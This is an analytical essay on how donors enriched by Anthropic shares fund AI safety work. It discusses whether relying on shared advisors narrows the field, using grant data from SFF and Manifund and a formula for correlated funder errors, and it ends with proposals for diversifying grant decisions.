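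An advisor who persuades such a donor to fund METR does not reduce the field's diversity, at least for now. The advice could still reduce it later if the donor would otherwise have waited and found something new to fund. But AI is advancing quickly, and a grant made in five years may be too late to matter.

Without an advisor, other donors would choose for themselves, but they might choose much the same groups. They are most likely to hear of organisations with a reputation and a communications team. Karnofsky has said that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community", so their friends may recommend the same groups an advisor would.

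They may also prefer groups that don't threaten their employer. Transformer quoted an online commenter who expected donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also wrote that PauseAI, the new nonprofit Evitable, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for two decades, were unlikely to get much from sales of Anthropic stock. An advisor with no stake in Anthropic could counter this bias by recommending the company's critics. The advisors don't publish enough to show how often they do this.

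A donor can also hand the decision to people outside the three advisors.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors and tries to act quickly. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports more than 150 grants. The fund covers governance, technical research and AI testing, so it differs from Coefficient more in speed than in subject. According to Manifund, its manager, JueYan Zhang, also chairs Founders Pledge's investment committee and helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund make early grants. Donors who turn to the fund for a separate view are therefore still dealing with someone in the same network.

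The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators direct portions of Jaan Tallinn's money without having to agree. Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and can revise the estimates after talking to the others. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values letting each evaluator direct another dollar. Software combines the two sets of estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the result.

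In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve evaluators, six in a main track and three each in tracks named Freedom and Fairness. They recommended $34.3 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the share for AI at 86%. The table gives some of the amounts from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The table's last column shows the money that the software allocated by averaging all the evaluators' estimates.

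| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS, a research group | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $0 | $0 | $195,000 | $0 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |

Of the 88 applications on the fund's list, 33 received money from only one of the three tracks, and nine from all three. A committee that needed every track's consent would have funded far fewer. These figures somewhat overstate how much the tracks disagreed, since an evaluator has less reason to give to a group once someone else has met most of its needs. The final list includes many groups that Coefficient also funds, such as MATS, METR and RAND, as well as individual researchers and small theoretical projects.

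Manifund's regrantors are individuals who each receive a budget, decide alone what to fund, and usually post their reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors and 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant. Recent recipients include a new research group in Sydney and a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI. One regrantor backed Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, partly because it has trouble raising money from "the usual suspects".

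Even so, the project that received the most money in the year from spring 2025 was Forethought, with $365,000 from five regrantors. Coefficient and Longview were also recommending it. This may be because Forethought is very good, because the regrantors and advisors have been reading the same things, or both.

The Transformative AI Fund succeeds the Long-Term Future Fund and has a full-time team. It plans to accept applications from anyone at any time and make most grants for less than $150,000. It started with about $1 million and has no grant record to compare yet. Most of its money will go to technical safety and AI governance, as Coefficient's does, but it hopes to find people before larger funders have heard of them.

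**Humanity AI** is furthest from the advisors' priorities. Ten older foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, have committed $500 million over five years, according to *Ten Foundations Pledge $500M to Shape AI Around People, Not Profit* (Almeida, 2026). Each makes its own grants and pays into a pooled fund at Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. They work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. MacArthur's early grants included $2 million each for the AI Now Institute and the Brookings Institution. A donor most worried about unemployment would find more to fund here than at Coefficient or Longview, though much of the work is outside what the advisors consider AI safety.

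All three groups that Transformer expected to miss out have received support through these channels. PauseAI US has raised money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and through Manifund. One Manifund regrantor gave Evitable $5,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, although $1.4 million of that depends on other donors also giving.

The effect of shared advice on the field's diversity therefore depends mostly on what the donor would do without it. A donor who moved from Longview to the Tactical Opportunities Fund would probably support some different groups working on the same problems. If she joined Humanity AI, she would fund different problems, and if she left her shares in an account, she would fund nothing.

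### What an independent judgement is worth

Different funding choices have value only if some of them are good. A group of funders can judge projects better than one funder because their mistakes partly cancel out, but only to the extent that those mistakes differ.

Suppose *n* funders each estimate the value of a project. Each estimate has an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two funders have correlation *r*. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

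*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If *m* funders made completely independent errors, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent funders that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation of errors | Worth of 3 funders | Worth of 10 funders | Worth of any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 10.00 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | At most 5.00 |
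| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | At most 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | At most 1.25 |

If funders' judgements have a correlation of 0.2, ten funders are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to only 1.2, and a hundred new donors with the same advisors would hardly improve the field's judgement, however much money they added.

Which advisors join matters far more than how many do. For example, three advisors whose errors correlate at 0.8 are together only as informative as 1.15 advisors with independent errors. Adding a fourth like them raises that number to 1.18, while adding one whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 2.15, if donors weight the opinions properly.

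Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety funders, and it can't be calculated from the overlap in their grants, because the formula concerns only their mistakes. The advisors talk to the same people and have similar careers, which suggests that *r* is fairly high. One critic, whose own policy group had failed to win some of these funders' support, looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five funders, including Coefficient and Longview, and found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. People with the same training are more likely to overlook the same things, even if they sometimes disagree, as Tallinn's evaluators do.

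Coefficient Giving, for example, started late on technical safety grants. It was slow to act on a view it already held, and in October 2025 it described itself as playing catch-up.

The problem was slowness more than mistaken beliefs, and shared advisors pass delays on to donors. If the team that investigates technical grants is too small or too slow, every donor who relies on its recommendations has to wait. A fund with its own staff could go ahead, as the Tactical Opportunities Fund did. But that fund has raised about $30 million in three years, less than a tenth of what Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2025, so it could only begin to fill the gap. No one has published a comparison of what the early grants and Coefficient's later ones achieved, so the case rests mainly on Coefficient's opinion of its own record.

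### The cost of knowing too little

Poor judgment reduces the value of a donor's independence but does not necessarily remove it. Suppose an independent amateur's typical error is twice an expert's. The variance of her error is then four times as large, so her opinion is worth a quarter of an expert's. If weighted correctly, it would still improve the combined judgment of the three like-minded advisors more than adding another like them would.

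Donors don't pool their opinions this way. A donor who ignores the experts relies on her own estimates to allocate all her money. If she rates 50 groups and funds the one she rates highest, she will tend to pick a group she has overrated, and the larger her errors, the more she will overrate it. An advisor's knowledge protects her from this even if the advisor has blind spots.

Besides wasting money, bad grants can harm both the donor and other organisations in the field. A clumsy campaign can turn legislators against a sensible bill, and a sudden large grant can push a small group to hire people it can't manage.

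Kat Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked hard in one area of technology have had little time to understand other problems. AI safety may be an exception for Anthropic's employees. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has severely criticised effective altruism, said he would be very enthusiastic if they used the money to improve their own industry, because they are the experts on it. An Anthropic researcher may judge a technical proposal better than an advisor does, but she is likely to be weaker at judging lobbying groups, and she has a financial interest in how regulators treat her employer.

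Experts as a group can also make mistakes. Priya Shanker, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, cited Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million effort to reform Newark's schools, which began with a largely fixed plan and too little local support. Shanker urged the new AI donors to learn from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which have spent decades dealing with people who disagree with them. That experience is most relevant to AI policy, where proposals need public consent as well as technical merit.

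Nearly all the new donors share a risk that better advice would not remove. As TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out, much of the next wave of money for scrutinising AI companies will come from shares in those companies. If the shares collapse in value, these donors will all have less to give at once, even if they have different advisors.

### The advisors' reply

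Coefficient agrees with much of the criticism. In its October 2025 essay, it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures supplied a large share of AI safety funding, and asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Its staff have said they hope for several funders as large as Good Ventures, with different strategies and strengths. They also say they have funded hundreds of people who disagree with them on fundamental questions, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

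Berger took the same position in July, when he said he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". He pointed out that Coefficient was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025.

There is also a practical case for sharing advice. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she always meant Coefficient's research to be infrastructure that other donors with similar principles could use. If ten new donors each hired three grantmakers instead, they would need 30 people, and by one rough estimate only about 50 people make AI safety grants now. Most of the 30 would have to come from existing funders or start with little experience. These new hires would then ask the same research groups the same questions.

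Coefficient has also acted on this invitation, which is stronger evidence than the invitation itself that it does not want to control the field. It sends donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and it recommended Forethought after Good Ventures had declined to fund it.

But as Transformer pointed out, the invitation works only if Anthropic's employees don't leave their decisions to Coefficient. Berger's remark about dominance was also a forecast about philanthropy as a whole, whereas in AI safety, Coefficient still accounts for more than half of expected spending in 2026. Donors who want to take up the invitation need a way to use what the advisors know without always reaching the same conclusions.

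### Keeping the advice and widening the choice

The simplest step is to get a second opinion from someone who hasn't discussed the grant with the first advisor. By the formula above, two judges whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 1.1 independent judges, and at 0.2 they are worth 1.7. A donor therefore gains more from asking a security engineer or a former congressional aide than from asking another advisor in the same circle. If two advisors assess the same group, each could write down a rating before they talk. Grantmakers have little time, so it makes sense to reserve second opinions for large grants and for groups that one advisor has rejected.

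Donors can also split the decision. Someone with $3 million could give three evaluators $1 million each and let them fund whatever they like, as Tallinn does on a larger scale. An unusual project then needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to get started. Some of the money will go to projects that the other two rightly dislike, so the method suits small early grants better than a $50 million commitment.

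The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone. METR, for instance, would have received a further $220,000 in the smaller case and $1.21 million in the larger. Other donors can use the list without paying into the fund, but if they simply copy it, they add money and no new judgement. The list would be more useful if it gave the evaluators' reasons and showed where they disagreed.

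Donors would learn even more from rejections. An advisor may turn a group down because its managers are weak, because its work is outside the advisor's priorities or because nobody had time to review it. The first reason should worry a donor, but the other two might lead her to consider the group herself. Naming every rejected group would embarrass applicants and discourage candid references. Advisors could instead publish the number of rejections for each reason, and pass on a group's name and application if the group agrees. Coefficient already does something similar when a proposal doesn't suit Good Ventures, recommending it to other funders, but only if its own staff think the proposal is strong.

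Written criteria would help donors see where they disagree with an advisor. The critic who looked into grantmakers' careers wants AI safety funders to score applications against published standards, as many public agencies and older foundations do, and to allow exceptions if they are explained. If donors could see that an advisor gave little weight to public campaigning, they could decide whether to do the same. But if every advisor used the same criteria, their mistakes would become more alike.

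Finally, a donor can give most of her money on an advisor's advice and let other people direct the rest. An Anthropic employee with $10 million might give $8 million on Longview's advice and have a few people who know the field, but don't work for an advisor or a large funder, decide where the other $2 million goes. She would lose little if they chose badly. Two million dollars would cover PauseAI US's projected budget for more than four years, or fund about 130 grants of the size Manifund's regrantors usually make.
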